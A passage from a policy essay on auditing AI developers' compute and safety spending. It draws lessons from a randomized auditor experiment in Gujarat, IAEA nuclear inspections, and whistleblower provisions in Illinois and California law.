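Researchers in India have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor. The state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

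- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent teams went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

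The factories also polluted less than those under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system made competent auditors dishonest, and that screening them more carefully wouldn't have been enough.

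The safeguards in Illinois cover only part of what changed in the experiment:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Does someone repeat the auditor's work? | Not routinely | Yes, for a random sample | The Act doesn't require it |

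An Illinois developer can't pay its auditor more for a good report, but it can hire a different one next year. The state could remove this pressure on auditors by assigning them itself. SB 315 already makes large developers share the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors from a fund.

Random rechecks would need some adjustment because there are so few AI developers. If a regulator rechecks 20% of audits, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has a 0.8^10, or 11%, chance of escaping a recheck, while an auditor with a single client has an 80% chance. With perhaps a dozen developers to cover, a regulator could recheck part of every audit instead.

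The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It also concerned a physical quantity that a second team could remeasure. Chip-hours are similar, but two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a project counts as safety work. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work much better for compute totals than for safety labels.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

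Even an honest auditor can miss a site nobody has told her about. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, missed such sites in Iraq.

For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked mainly from each country's own declarations. They compared a plant's records with what they could weigh and measure, and used seals and cameras to detect whether anyone had moved material between visits. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is less than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. Compute accounting follows the same logic but uses chip-hours instead of kilograms.

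Iraq had accepted these inspections, and the IAEA had found no diversion of the material Iraq declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in buildings they had not inspected at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. A defector and intelligence from other countries helped them work out where to look.

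In 1997 the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can sign to give inspectors more information and access. Most of its additions have a plausible counterpart in verifying compute use.

| What the protocol added | Nuclear inspections | Possible counterpart for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Broader declarations | Uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment | Chip orders, power contracts and data centres under construction |
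| Trade information | Exports of specified equipment, and imports on request | Chip suppliers' sales records |
| Access at short notice | Any building on a nuclear site, usually within 24 hours and sometimes within two | Any building on a declared data-centre campus |
| Wider environmental sampling | Swabs that can pick up traces of uranium | Measurements of power use or heat |

Broader declarations help because they give inspectors more to compare. A country that hides a plant must also leave it out of its reports on equipment, research and trade, and other countries may report their side of the trade. A developer with an undeclared cluster would face the same difficulty.

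Computing leaves less physical evidence than uranium enrichment. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad, a warehouse in Iran that the government had not declared as a nuclear site. Chips that trained a model last year keep no comparable trace of that work, so a late inspection might reveal only that the chips exist. Inspectors of compute would depend more on records that outsiders kept at the time, such as the electricity company's meter readings.

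The protocol is also stronger than the AI arrangements on the other questions about access. The IAEA picks its inspectors, though a country can reject individuals. Member states jointly fund the agency, and its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. But countries can decline to sign the protocol, and Iran, which had been applying it voluntarily, stopped in 2021. A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can likewise end their access.

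### Employees who report what they know

Whistleblowers can disclose facts that company records leave out. An engineer may know about a cluster missing from the log, and a researcher may know that her manager relabelled a product team as a safety team. In the US cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, employees exposed more corporate frauds than auditors did. But most of the employees who were publicly identified said they lost their jobs or had their duties changed as a result.

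Illinois prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Concealing a model that exceeded the compute threshold could lead to such a violation. Mislabelling safety spending would violate the Act only if it broke the developer's own framework or made a public statement about its safety work misleading.

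The Act covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician or an accountant would often know more than these employees about hidden compute or relabelled costs, but may not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California's SB 53 defines covered employees in much the same way.

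In Illinois, the law also protects an employee only if she reports to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on the list, so this protection would probably not have helped an employee in Korbak's position, even if the law had applied to him.

Money can encourage people to report wrongdoing. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. An employee of an AI company could seek an SEC reward for reporting a false figure in a prospectus, but reporting a false entry in a job log would qualify only if the entry also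 broke securities law.

An employee's tip is usually a starting point that helps an auditor decide which contract or building to examine, because the employee may have seen only part of a project or misunderstood it. Developers could make tips rarer by splitting up sensitive work so that few people understand the whole. Tips may also become rarer unintentionally as AI agents take over more of the work and fewer employees know what each job is for.

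### Trade secrets, security, cost and scarce auditors

Developers have good reasons to protect their records. A competitor could learn from a job log which training methods a company was testing and how much compute it had devoted to each. According to The X Radio, lawmakers amended the Illinois law to address objections from Anthropic and others, including by adding protocols for proprietary information. Developers can also require auditors to read documents on site without copying anything or taking notes.

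These rules protect secrets without preventing a thorough audit, provided the auditor can see everything on site and regulators receive an unredacted verdict. A regulator often needs to know only whether a model exceeded 10^26 operations, not its architecture or data. The nuclear protocol uses a similar compromise called managed access, which lets a country cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

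Auditing compute and spending poses less of a security problem than testing unreleased models, where every additional person with access could steal a model or have their account hacked. An auditor needs logs, contracts, payroll records and permission to walk through the data centre, and doesn't need the models. This access is sensitive too, but much less dangerous if misused.

Cost is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover. The $400,000 of credits in the METR investigation is about 1/22,000 of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the Illinois audit. That amount excludes the investigators' salaries and OpenAI staff time, and continuous monitoring would cost more than a single investigation. But even fifty times that amount would be a small part of the largest developers' budgets.

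The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, at most 18 working days in total, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called "completely inadequate human time". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the California law, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors. The study's contributors illustrate how small the field is. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives developers' reports, and one adviser to OpenAI.

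Governments can recruit some experts themselves. The European Union appointed 60 to a scientific panel in June 2026, and TNW reports that a third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Regulators could also have accountants and data-centre engineers, with some instruction, check contracts, count chips and reconcile chip-hours, leaving AI specialists to judge whether disputed jobs count as training, evaluation or safety research. Unless the pool of auditors grows, assigning them to companies at random would help only a little, because the same few organisations would keep auditing the same few companies and would still depend on those companies' goodwill for other research.
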